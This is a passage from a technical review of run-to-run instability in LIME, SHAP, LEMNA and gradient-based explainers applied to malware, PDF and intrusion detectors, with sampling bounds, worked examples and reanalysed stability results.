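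*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that the same rate holds for linear models with numeric features. With probability at least $1-\eta$, LIME's coefficients lie within a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/n}$ of fixed values. Even a linear model produces noise here, because LIME records only whether each number falls in the same range as the original value and discards the variation within a range. In 20 repeated runs on a 13-feature linear model, 1,000 samples were enough for the coefficients to cluster around the values the theory predicted.

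Their second analysis, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers any bounded model and stays close to the default software for numeric tables, which is what someone would normally use on features like EMBER's. The software cuts the range of each feature into quartiles. For every sample it picks a quartile at random for each feature, draws a value within it, and records a 1 if this is the quartile of the original file. By default it draws 5,000 samples. The analysis gives a number of samples that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\eta$. For $d$ features, $p$ ranges per feature, a kernel width of $\nu$ and scores no larger than $C$, the dominant term is

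$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2^{15}\,C^2\,d^7\,p^8\,e^{2/\nu^2}\,\log(8d/\eta)}{c^{4d}\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad c=\frac1p+\Bigl(1-\frac1p\Bigr)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

For ten features, the default width, scores up to 1 and an error below 0.05 with 95% probability, the bound is about $6\times10^{20}$ samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real runs converge with far fewer. The bound shows that LIME settles on fixed weights as $n$ grows, but it is too loose to help choose $n$.

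### The proximity kernel

LIME's distance weights can leave very few copies that count. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. If a copy keeps each feature with probability one half and its weight is $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$ when $m$ features are off, the expected share of useful samples is roughly

$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n}=\left[\frac{(1+q)^2}{2(1+q^2)}\right]^d,\qquad q=e^{-1/\sigma^2}$$

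With 20 features and $\sigma=1$, the share is 2%, so 500 samples count as about ten. With 40 features it is 0.04%, and one or two copies that lie close to the original dominate the fit. LIME's default for tables avoids this by widening the kernel as the number of features grows ($\nu=\sqrt{0.75d}$, or $\sigma^2=1.5d$ in the notation above), which keeps about 99% of the samples useful. However, the explanation then describes the detector's average behaviour over copies that lack many of the file's features, which may not be what an analyst means by "near this file".

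The default for images is much narrower, with $\sigma=0.25$. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) calculates its effect on an image with 20 regions. A copy with one region switched off gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy with half of them off gets about $10^{-70}$. Only about two copies in 100,000 have at most one region off. LIME adds a ridge penalty to the weighted errors. When the errors carry almost no weight, the penalty dominates and pulls every coefficient towards zero, so the ranking depends on the small differences that remain. For one image, two runs of 16,384 samples had a Jaccard similarity below 0.4. Setting all the sample weights to 1 made LIME more stable at this width, while removing the penalty helped only a little.

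Tan and colleagues also derive a newer bound for on/off features. Ignoring logarithms and the error term, the bound for LIME is on the order of $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$ samples. It falls to $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$ if the program draws nearby copies more often and does not reweight them afterwards. Both versions converge to the same weights, so the factor $2^{8d}$ reflects the drawing of copies that the kernel then discards. These are also upper bounds, so the difference in practice may not match the difference between them, but their experiments on images also suggest that the second version needs fewer samples.

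In their security experiments, Warnecke and colleagues measured proximity with cosine similarity. A copy that keeps half of an app's strings has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the original. If this similarity is used directly as the copy's weight, most copies count almost equally, so the kernel is probably not the main source of the noise.

The width can also affect a feature's weight without any randomness. For the function $10x_1-10x_2$, Garreau and von Luxburg found that changing the width from 1 to 0.53 reduced the weight of $x_2$ to zero, although $x_2$ matters as much as $x_1$. This effect comes from a change of setting, so it isn't run-to-run instability. But a feature whose weight settles near zero will get a positive sign in some runs and a negative one in others.

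### Correlated features, rare flips and feature selection

LIME's default software draws each feature independently, even if two features nearly always occur together in real files, so Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the samples keep no trace of the correlation. This lets the regression tell the two features apart, which would be difficult with real files. But many of the samples are combinations that never occur in practice, such as an app that calls the text-message function without the permission. Training did little or nothing to make the detector's scores for such inputs sensible. If those scores are irregular, a straight line fits them badly, and the larger errors make every coefficient noisier.

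The choice of perturbation distribution therefore affects how stable the explanation is. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, compared five distributions on network traffic and found that Beta and Pareto often gave the most consistent top features. Changing the distribution also changes which inputs the explanation describes, so some of the added consistency may come from explaining the classifier in a region where it behaves more simply.

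In malware detection, many of the altered copies that a black-box explainer tests carry little information. Warnecke and colleagues found that the explainer needs some copies to land in the opposite class, and that 5% can be enough. At that rate, 500 copies include 25 informative ones on average, and the number typically varies between 20 and 30 from run to run. With the Drebin features, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malicious. Switching off a few malicious features can make malware look benign, but switching off features of a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. Benign apps are therefore harder to explain, and so are malicious files that a detector missed, because it scored them as benign.

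LIME's last step can turn a small error into a visible change. In the simple case where the samples make the features uncorrelated, the lasso compares each estimated effect $\hat\beta_i$ with a threshold $t$ and returns

$$\operatorname{sign}(\hat\beta_i)\,\max\bigl(|\hat\beta_i|-t,\;0\bigr)$$

A feature whose true effect equals the threshold enters the explanation in about half of the runs, however many samples each run uses. More samples only narrow the range of effects for which it is uncertain whether a feature is included.

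### More features than samples

Warnecke and colleagues used 500 perturbation samples for LIME and LEMNA, but one of their Android detectors reads every instruction in an app, which can produce more than 500,000 features. Each sample supplies one equation for the weights. Even with only 5,000 features, 500 equations would leave at least 4,500 independent ways to change the weights without changing the fit to any sample. The samples alone therefore cannot determine the weights, and the solution also depends on a regulariser, the penalty that a regression places on large weights.

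The toy detector shows what the penalty then decides. Suppose a run draws only two copies, and the regression starts from the known score of 0.05 for an app with no features. The copy without the address scores 0.75 and the copy without the call scores 0.35, which gives

$$w_p+w_c=0.70,\qquad w_p+w_a=0.30$$

Any value of $w_p$ solves both equations. With a penalty just strong enough to select one solution, the lasso gives the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, and ridge regression gives the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The table shows these solutions for all three pairs of copies that lack one feature each.

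| Feature missing from each copy | Penalty | Permission | Call | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address; call | Lasso | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Address; call | Ridge | 0.33 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Address; permission | Lasso | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Address; permission | Ridge | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Call; permission | Lasso | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Call; permission | Ridge | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

A fit to all eight possible copies gives weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. With two copies, the lasso leaves the address out of two explanations and ranks it first in the third. Ridge regression gives the address a slightly negative weight in two of the three, although the address always raises the score. Every solution in the table fits its own samples perfectly, so an analyst could not detect the problem by checking the fit.

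The lasso has an advantage if only a few features matter. If the samples are independent and the score is nearly linear, it can find $k$ relevant features among $d$ with on the order of $k\ln(d/k)$ samples. For ten relevant features among 5,000, this expression is about 62, so 500 samples might be plenty. A detector that responds to long sequences or to combinations of features doesn't meet these conditions.

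The problem can also be smaller than the length of the feature vector suggests. With an explainer that only switches features off, the penalty sets the weights of absent strings to zero in every run, so for an app with 40 Drebin strings, the explainer has to estimate only 40 weights from 500 samples. The number of weights doesn't fall in this way for the detector that reads instructions, because every instruction in the app can be switched off.

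### LEMNA's mixture

LEMNA is subject to the same sampling error as LIME but has more weights to estimate. Guo and colleagues used six components for 135 PDF features, which gives up to 810 coefficients, too many for their 500 samples to determine. Warnecke and colleagues used three components, with up to 405 coefficients. If the components share the 500 samples equally, each gets about 167. The error of an ordinary regression grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{n-d}$ when the number of features $d$ approaches the number of samples $n$, so fitting 135 weights to 167 samples gives errors more than three times as large as fitting them to all 500.

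The fused lasso does not help here, since both teams effectively switched it off for PDF features. For sequences of instructions, Warnecke and colleagues set its limit on the total difference between neighbouring weights to 0.001, so no two weights in a sequence can differ by more than that. A small sampling error can therefore change the ranking. In one malicious app, LEMNA marked 2,048 instructions as relevant where LRP marked 14.

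The fitting procedure can also add randomness. Expectation–maximisation can stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve but that is not the best overall. If the initial guess is random, two runs on identical samples may end at different solutions.

More samples would not necessarily solve this. In the toy detector, two components can reproduce the scores of all eight copies exactly, and they can do so in two ways. In both, one component is $0.05+0.10p+0.20a$. The component that covers the full app can be either of these:

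$$0.05+0.10\,p+0.60\,c+0.20\,a\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.05+0.70\,p+0.20\,a$$

Both explanations give the full app its correct score of 0.95. One attributes 0.60 to the call, while the other attributes nothing to the call and 0.70 to the permission. The data give no basis for preferring either explanation, because the detector responds only when the call and the permission occur together, and their roles are interchangeable. Which explanation results depends on the starting point, and the $1/\sqrt n$ rule no longer applies. Fixing the starting point would make the choice repeatable, but it would still be just as arbitrary.

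### Explainers that repeat exactly

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP use no random draws, so they return the same attributions on every run. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same is true of most white-box explainers of image classifiers.

These calculations can repeat the same error on every run. With 64 steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, Integrated Gradients gives the call in the toy detector 0.305, while the exact integral is 0.300. This error of 0.005 is as large as the standard error from averaging 100 random draws with $s=0.05$, but rerunning the method won't reveal it.

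TreeSHAP accounts for every feature subset without sampling. The tests on the path to a leaf determine which subsets lead there, so TreeSHAP can add up the Shapley weights of those subsets leaf by leaf. It then adds the results across trees, because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values. For EMBER's 100 trees, this gives the same attributions on every run if any background data stays the same. KernelSHAP also gives the same attributions on every run when it can score every subset and the background data is fixed, so black-box explainers are random only when they sample.

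Some variation can remain even without deliberate sampling. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In single precision, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order on each run. The resulting differences are usually around the seventh significant digit, so they could swap the ranks of two features only if their attributions were nearly equal.

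A sampled baseline has a much larger effect. Some versions of Integrated Gradients average over baselines drawn at random from the data, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. Both methods use the network's parameters, but their results still have sampling error because they average over random draws. For the linear detector, Integrated Gradients with 100 randomly drawn apps as baselines gives `SEND_SMS` a standard error of 0.025, the same as KernelSHAP with 100 background apps.

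## Repeated-run experiments on security classifiers

In 2020, Warnecke and colleagues published the most detailed measurements so far of run-to-run instability in malware detectors. They rebuilt four deep-learning systems from earlier papers, ran six explainers three times on the same inputs, and compared the top features.

| System | What it classifies | Input | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
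| Drebin+ | Android apps | Drebin strings | Fully connected | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDF documents | 135 yes-or-no features | Fully connected | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android apps | Every instruction, up to about 520,000 | Convolutional | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | C and C++ code, for vulnerabilities | 50 tokens | Recurrent | 90.8% |

LIME and LEMNA used 500 perturbation samples per run, and the SHAP explanations came from KernelSHAP. The lists contained the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD. The mean overlap between runs was as follows:

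| System | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.4205 | 0.257 | 1.000 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 | 1.000 |
| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 | 1.000 |

None of the sampling explainers reached 0.5 on any system. LIME's 0.446 on the PDF detector is consistent with about four features making the top ten in every run and the other six being chosen at random each time. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the white-box explainers are more stable by a factor of at least 2.5 on every system. In their table, however, the factor for LIME is about 2.1 on Drebin+, 2.2 on Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker, and 25 on DAMD.

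The two conflicting LEMNA explanations of one PDF, described at the beginning, come from the same study. The printed excerpt covers 15 features, including the number of JavaScript markers (`count_js`), the position of the first page (`pos_page_min`) and the length of the longest data stream (`len_stream_max`). At LEMNA's average overlap of 0.304, two top-ten lists for a PDF share three features, so an analyst who looked at both would have 17 different features to check.

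High accuracy does not prevent this instability. The PDF network classifies 99.4% of documents correctly, but its black-box explanations still change by more than half. Hwang and colleagues similarly found, outside security, that SHAP explanations differed between runs even for high-confidence predictions.

### Comparison with chance

LIME has the same overlap of 0.446 on Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker, but correcting for chance with Kuncheva's index separates the two systems:

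| System | Expected overlap of random lists | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicus+ | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Even these corrected values may be too high. VulDeePecker pads short code snippets to 50 tokens, and padding is unlikely to rank high in an explanation. For a snippet with 30 real tokens, random lists of those tokens would have an overlap of 0.33, and LIME's 0.446 would fall to 0.17 after correction. The PDF detector has a similar problem, because the explainers perturb a document by setting features to 0, which has no effect on features that are already 0. If 60 of the 135 features are present, LIME's corrected score is 0.34.

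For Drebin+, the correction for chance depends almost entirely on how many strings an app contains. If chance is calculated over the full feature vector, it is close to zero, and KernelSHAP's score of 0.257 looks low but above chance. In an app with 40 strings, the chance level is 0.25, so KernelSHAP would be hardly better than chance. LIME would still be clearly above it, with a corrected score of 0.31.

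On DAMD, LIME's overlap of 0.040 means that two of its 50 instructions reappeared in the next run. KernelSHAP's overlap of 0.007 means that about one instruction was shared in every three pairs of runs. Random lists would also overlap by 0.007 in an app with about 7,100 instructions, but by only 0.0001 in the largest app in the data. Nearly the whole list changes between runs, so it matters little to an analyst whether KernelSHAP's true overlap is slightly above chance.

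### Stability and accuracy

An explanation that changes between runs could still be useful if every version lists features that matter. Warnecke and colleagues tested this separately by removing an input's top-ranked features a few at a time and recording how far the score for the original class fell. They summarise each result as the area under the curve of score against number of features removed. A low value means the score fell quickly, and a value near 1 means removing the features barely affected it.

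| System | LIME | LEMNA | KernelSHAP | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |

On DAMD, the black-box explainers were both unstable and wrong. Removing the instructions they ranked highest hardly changed the score, while removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients or LRP changed it substantially. With 500 samples per run, the black-box explainers missed a repeatable pattern that the network had learned. In each of the three malware families that Warnecke and colleagues examined, Integrated Gradients and LRP picked out identical instruction sequences in every member. For the GoldDream family, this sequence is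 in the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

On VulDeePecker, by contrast, LIME was about as accurate as Integrated Gradients (0.571 against 0.574), although more than half of its list changed from run to run. Two different lists can evidently both contain tokens that the network uses, perhaps because the tokens partly duplicate each other. Gradients returned the same list every time, but removing its features had little effect. Low overlap between runs is therefore a reason to distrust any single list, but the degree of overlap doesn't prove whether the listed features are relevant.

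### Empty explanations of benign apps

Some black-box explanations fail more completely. In the KernelSHAP explanation of one benign Android app, every weight is zero. The gradient method attributed the same classification to the touchscreen feature, the launcher entry and the permission to use the internet.

The zeros arise when every perturbation sample stays in the original class, which leaves the regression nothing to fit. In their appendix, Warnecke and colleagues give the share of inputs that reach the rough minimum of 5% of samples in the opposite class:

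| System | Benign inputs | Malicious or vulnerable inputs | All inputs that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

The paper gives three different shares for the benign Drebin+ apps: 31% in the main text, 32.6% in the text of the appendix and 24.2% in the table. With malware making up only about 4% of the apps in the Drebin data, the overall figure of 66.3% fits a share of 31% best. Most benign apps fall short on any of the three figures.

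Regressing on the continuous score instead of the label might recover some information about benign apps, but only if removing features noticeably changes the score.

These failures also make the Drebin+ stability scores harder to interpret. Warnecke and colleagues report one average per system, without separating benign from malicious inputs. If most of the sampled apps were benign, much of the score may come from near-empty explanations, in which tiny errors or the software's tie-breaking rule determine the top ten features. Someone investigating a malware alarm would want the score for malicious apps alone.

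### Running time and copied models

The obvious response to an unstable explanation is to run the explainer again, but the time this takes varies widely. LIME took 0.03 seconds to explain a Drebin+ app, so ten runs would take about 0.3 seconds. LEMNA needed about 690 seconds for an average DAMD app, or nearly two hours for ten runs. These times exclude creating and classifying the perturbation samples.

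For people without access to the network, Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the original's predictions and then applied LRP, a white-box explainer, to the copies. LRP's top ten features for a copy overlapped with its top ten for the original network by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and about 0.55 on Mimicus+. Both figures are higher than the overlap between LIME runs on the same systems (0.480 and 0.446).

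The approach assumes the user can query the original model as often as necessary, which a commercial scanner may not allow. Copies of the Drebin+ network agreed more with each other (about 0.85) than with the original, so they share errors that comparing them would not reveal.

### Disagreement between explainers

Bhusal and colleagues compared explainers on a system-log anomaly detector, a PDF malware detector and two image classifiers. Their results show how run-to-run instability complicates other comparisons, although they did not measure repeated runs.

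Their PDF network uses the same 135 features as Mimicus+, and they list each explainer's top ten features for a set of malicious documents. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a related white-box method, produced the same ten features in the same order. LIME and SHAP had three features in common, and LIME and Integrated Gradients had one, barely more than chance. It is tempting to read the overlap of 0.3 between LIME and SHAP as a difference in what the two methods measure. But in the experiments of Warnecke and colleagues, LIME agreed with itself at only 0.446 on these features and KernelSHAP at 0.411, so much of the disagreement could be sampling noise. (The comparison is rough, because lists for a set of documents should be less noisy than lists for a single one.)

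Bhusal and colleagues also report max-sensitivity, which estimates how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The plain gradient had the highest value of the eight explainers, 0.726, although it returns identical weights whenever the input is the same. LIME scored 0.249 and SHAP 0.390. For a sampling explainer, the score combines the effect of the altered input with sampling noise, because the explanations of the original and altered inputs normally come from different random draws. Running the explainer twice on the unaltered input would show how much of the change is noise.

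A security expert who read different methods' explanations of a log anomaly asked for confidence levels because the methods ranked the events so differently. Repeated runs of LIME or SHAP could provide one kind of confidence level by showing how often each event appears among the top features.

### Intrusion detection

Recent work on malware explanations has focused on other sources of variation. For example, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, keep the malware detectors fixed and add redundant features. Newer repeated-run tests in security mostly concern intrusion detection, where a classifier labels network traffic as normal or as an attack.

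In *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) trained a LightGBM model (an ensemble of boosted trees) on 18 features from CICIDS-2017, a widely used collection of simulated traffic. They explained the same records twice with SHAP and twice with LIME. They report 100% consistency for SHAP, whose weights and rankings were identical every time, and 0% for LIME, whose weights and rankings changed every time.

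The paper does not name the SHAP variant, but the result suggests TreeSHAP, which is the usual choice for boosted trees and involves no sampling. KernelSHAP would have had to score all 262,144 subsets of the 18 features to be exact. The test therefore probably compares an exact calculation with a sampling method, and it offers no evidence that Shapley values are more stable than LIME when both depend on random samples.

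The 0% for LIME may also overstate its instability. The criterion is an exact match, and regression weights from two random samples will almost always differ in some decimal place. The rankings changed as well, but a single swap among the 18 features is enough to change a ranking. An analyst who reads only the top five might have seen the same features in both runs.

SHAP's explanations repeated perfectly in this experiment, but that did not make them more correct. Jemaa and colleagues compared both explainers with a formal method, which uses a logic solver to find a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. The average rank correlation with the formal explanations was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. These correlations are hard to interpret because the formal method only separates features inside the set from those outside it, which produces many ties, but they show no advantage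 for SHAP.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with four traffic datasets and three types of classifier. It measured the Jaccard similarity of the top features across repeated runs. Standard LIME scored a perfect 1.0 in six of the twelve dataset-classifier combinations, which seems to contradict the findings above.

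They then changed how LIME generates its samples. Standard LIME can create traffic that could never occur, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags set, or a minimum packet size above the maximum. Their protocol-aware version picks a protocol, draws the other discrete features from values in the training data, varies the numeric features and repairs any row that breaks a rule. In the six combinations where standard LIME had a perfect score, this version scored between 0.39 and 0.86. Its mean score was 0.575, which corresponds to a mean top-k overlap of at most 0.73.

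So LIME's perfect scores depended on which samples it tested. LIME may have been consistently describing how the classifiers respond to impossible traffic, or the classifiers' outputs may have barely changed across the samples and the software ordered tied features the same way each time. The protocol-aware version changes both the sampling and the repair step, so the experiment cannot show which change lowered the scores. The more realistic samples also did not improve the explanations by every measure. On the neural networks, the average correlation between LIME's weights and the effect of replacing features with their means fell from 0.28 to −0.07, although that test also creates unrealistic inputs.

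SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all scored 1.0 in this study, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to fixed deterministic computations.

### Process monitors

Yaacov and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of sampling explainers. Their data comes from business processes such as hospital treatment, traffic fines and loan applications, but the comparison is relevant here because the classifiers take sequences of events as input, much as some malware detectors take sequences of instructions or system calls. For each of 22 datasets, they trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model, chose ten correctly classified sequences and ran each explainer ten times with different seeds. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP with their own method, AC4PM, which generates similar sequences to look for events that caused the prediction.

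From each ranking, they took the smallest group of top events that reproduced the prediction and used the VSI to compare these groups between runs. LIME scored between 0.28 and 0.96 on the neural networks and between 0.64 and 0.98 on the trees. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets and scored between 0.23 and 1.0 on the others.

KernelSHAP's scores on the neural networks fall into two groups. With 10 to 26 types of event, it scored at least 0.78. On the three building-permit datasets that it could process, with 319 to 396 types of event, it scored 0.34 or less. LIME looks far better on those three, at 0.77 to 0.83, but its groups of events were also much larger. If an explanation includes 83% of the events in a sequence, two random explanations of that size will agree on 83% of their events. Using the average size of the explanations as the chance level gives a rough correction:

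| Dataset (neural network) | Explainer | Share of events in the explanation | VSI | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits (BPIC15_4) | LIME | 0.83 | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| Building permits (BPIC15_4) | KernelSHAP | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Building permits (BPIC15_4) | AC4PM | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis cases (sepsis_cases_2) | LIME | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Sepsis cases (sepsis_cases_2) | KernelSHAP | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

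On the building permits, LIME has a higher VSI than AC4PM, but after the correction its score is lower than AC4PM's and no better than chance. The correction is approximate because group sizes vary between sequences and runs, but it shows that a VSI of 0.81 can be almost meaningless when the explanation names most of the input.

### Why the results differ

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, report much smaller variation than any of these studies. They ran SHAP 100 times on one image of a handwritten digit and found an average difference of around 1% between the Shapley values. This figure doesn't measure how much the explanations of their malware classifiers varied, because they produced those with LIME.

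For the digit classifier, Amich and Eshete chose Deep Explainer, a SHAP variant for neural networks that passes contributions backwards through the network and compares the input with background examples. Unlike KernelSHAP, it does not sample coalitions. The 1% figure also describes weights rather than a list of top features, and Amich and Eshete do not state what it is a percentage of. If the average covers all 784 pixels of the image, the many blank pixels would lower it because their weights stay near zero.

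Published results disagree mostly because they use different variants of SHAP. Scores for "SHAP" range from 0.007 to 1.0, and the consistently perfect ones come from deterministic calculations. SHAP can be nearly as stable when the input is small. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP returned almost the same weights in every run on two small datasets, one about customer churn and one about diabetes. An intrusion detector with 18 features is closer in input size to these datasets than to a network that reads half a million instructions.

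The number of samples per feature explains part of the remaining variation. With 500 samples, LIME had ten per token on VulDeePecker, about four per feature on the PDF detector and roughly one per thousand instructions on the largest DAMD apps. This fits the collapse on DAMD, but it does not explain why VulDeePecker, with the most samples per feature, was less stable than the PDF detector after correcting for chance. The likely reason is that VulDeePecker uses a recurrent network, in which a token's effect depends on the tokens around it, and these interactions make the regression weights noisy. The process-monitor results also suggest that the model matters. On one of the building-permit datasets (BPIC15_4), KernelSHAP scored 0.23 for the neural network and 0.77 for the boosted trees.

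The number of runs is probably a minor factor. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* varied the number of runs and found that the stability scores of LIME and SHAP changed little, apart from a slight overestimate on one dataset with only five runs. Warnecke and colleagues used only three runs, but averaging over many inputs partly compensates for this, and no plausible error from the number of runs would raise an overlap of 0.04 to a usable level.

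The budget of 500 samples is a more serious limitation of their results. They tested LIME and LEMNA only at this setting, so the scores describe these explainers as configured in 2020. On the PDF detector, where a run takes a fraction of a second, an analyst could easily use 50,000 samples. By the $1/\sqrt n$ rule, this would cut the sampling error of LIME's weights to a tenth, although the overlap of the top-ten lists might not improve by the same factor.

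## Why feature rankings change more than the weights

An explanation can have accurate weights and still have an unreliable ranking, because the order of two features depends on the gap between their weights, and that gap can be much smaller than the weights themselves. Suppose two features have true weights that differ by $\Delta$, and a run estimates each weight with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimated difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the run puts the features in the wrong order with probability

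$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Suppose two features have true weights of 0.100 and 0.099, and each estimate has an error of about 1% ($\sigma=0.001$), similar to the variation that Amich and Eshete reported for SHAP. The formula gives $\Phi(-0.71)$, so the probability $p$ that a run reverses the pair is 24%. Two runs give different orders when exactly one of them reverses the pair, which has a probability of $2p(1-p)$, or 36%. If the second weight were 0.090, with the same error, reversals would practically never happen.

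Since $\sigma$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, reducing the reversals from 24% to 5% takes about 5.4 times as many samples. A gap one tenth as large takes 100 times as many samples for the same reliability. Gaps tend to shrink as the number of features grows. If 135 evenly spaced weights, starting from zero, added up to 0.90, adjacent weights would differ by only about 0.0001. Real explanations usually have a few larger weights at the top, but the weights in their long tails can be at least this close together.

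*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) compared the formula with observed reversals for 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. The noise in that test came from retraining the model, not from rerunning the explainer, but the calculation is the same.

| Gap divided by the noise in the difference | Pairs | Reversals expected | Reversals observed |
|---|---|---|---|
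| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 1.0 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3.0 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3.0 or more | 113 | 0% | 0% |

The formula works well except for the closest pairs, where it predicts more than twice as many reversals as occurred. The example pair's ratio of 0.71 is in the range where the formula fits.

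They also ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network for breast cancer data, drawing new background rows each time. With 50 rows, 11% of the 435 feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the runs, and with 200 rows this fell to 4%. That is close to the expected drop, since four times as many rows should halve the error and so roughly halve the number of pairs whose importances are close enough for their order to reverse. These figures may understate the problem for a single file, because the paper ranks features by global importance, typically an average over many inputs.

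### Correlated errors

The errors of two weights are often not independent, because a run uses the same samples to estimate both. The general formula is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}}}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two errors. If both weights tend to come out too high or too low together, their order is safer. For the weights 0.100 and 0.099, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the reversals from 24% to 16%, while a correlation of −0.5 raises them to 28%.

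Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, designed a sampling scheme around this effect. In each round, it draws one coalition and measures every feature against it, by removing the feature if it is in the coalition and adding it if it is not. The toy detector shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. The permission has a Shapley value of 0.40 and the call has 0.30, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03 after 100 draws. How often a run ranks the call above the permission depends on which samples the two features share:

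| Samples | Correlation of the errors | Runs that reverse the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random orders, the same for both features | −1 | 4.4% |
| 100 random orders for each feature separately | 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 random coalitions, the same for both features | 0.33 | 0.2% |

In a random order, whichever of the two features is added second gets their entire joint effect of 0.60, so every order that raises the call's weight lowers the permission's. With shared coalitions, both features get the 0.60 when the coalition contains both, and neither gets it when it contains neither. Sharing samples can therefore make a ranking more or less stable, even though the individual weights are equally accurate in all three cases.

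Additive explanations also introduce some negative correlation between the errors in different features' attributions. If the attributions must sum to a fixed total, overestimating one feature means underestimating others. Caraker and colleagues show that for $m$ features with equal error variances and a fixed total, the variance of the difference between two attributions is $m/(m-1)$ times what it would be with independent errors. With two features, the variance doubles, which would raise the reversals in the example from 24% to 31%. With 135 features, the variance increases by less than 1%.

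Redrawing the background data can instead change the attributions without changing their order. Suppose two permissions in the linear detector have similar weights and nearly always occur together in the background apps. A run that happens to draw many apps with one permission will also draw many with the other, so both attributions fall and their order usually stays the same.

### Features near the cutoff

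A top-k list changes only when a feature crosses the cutoff, but many pairs of features may be able to cross it. Kolpaczki and colleagues add up the reversal probabilities of all pairs with one feature inside the true top-k set $T$ and one outside:

$$P(\text{correct set})\;\ge\;1-\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\notin T}\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the estimated difference. Suppose three features with weights of 0.100 compete with three at 0.099 for the last three places, again with independent errors of 0.001. There are nine pairs across the cutoff, and each is reversed in 24% of runs. These probabilities sum to more than 1, so the bound gives no guarantee. The exact probability that a run picks the correct three is 26%. Reducing the error to 0.0003, which requires about 11 times as many samples, raises the bound to 92%.

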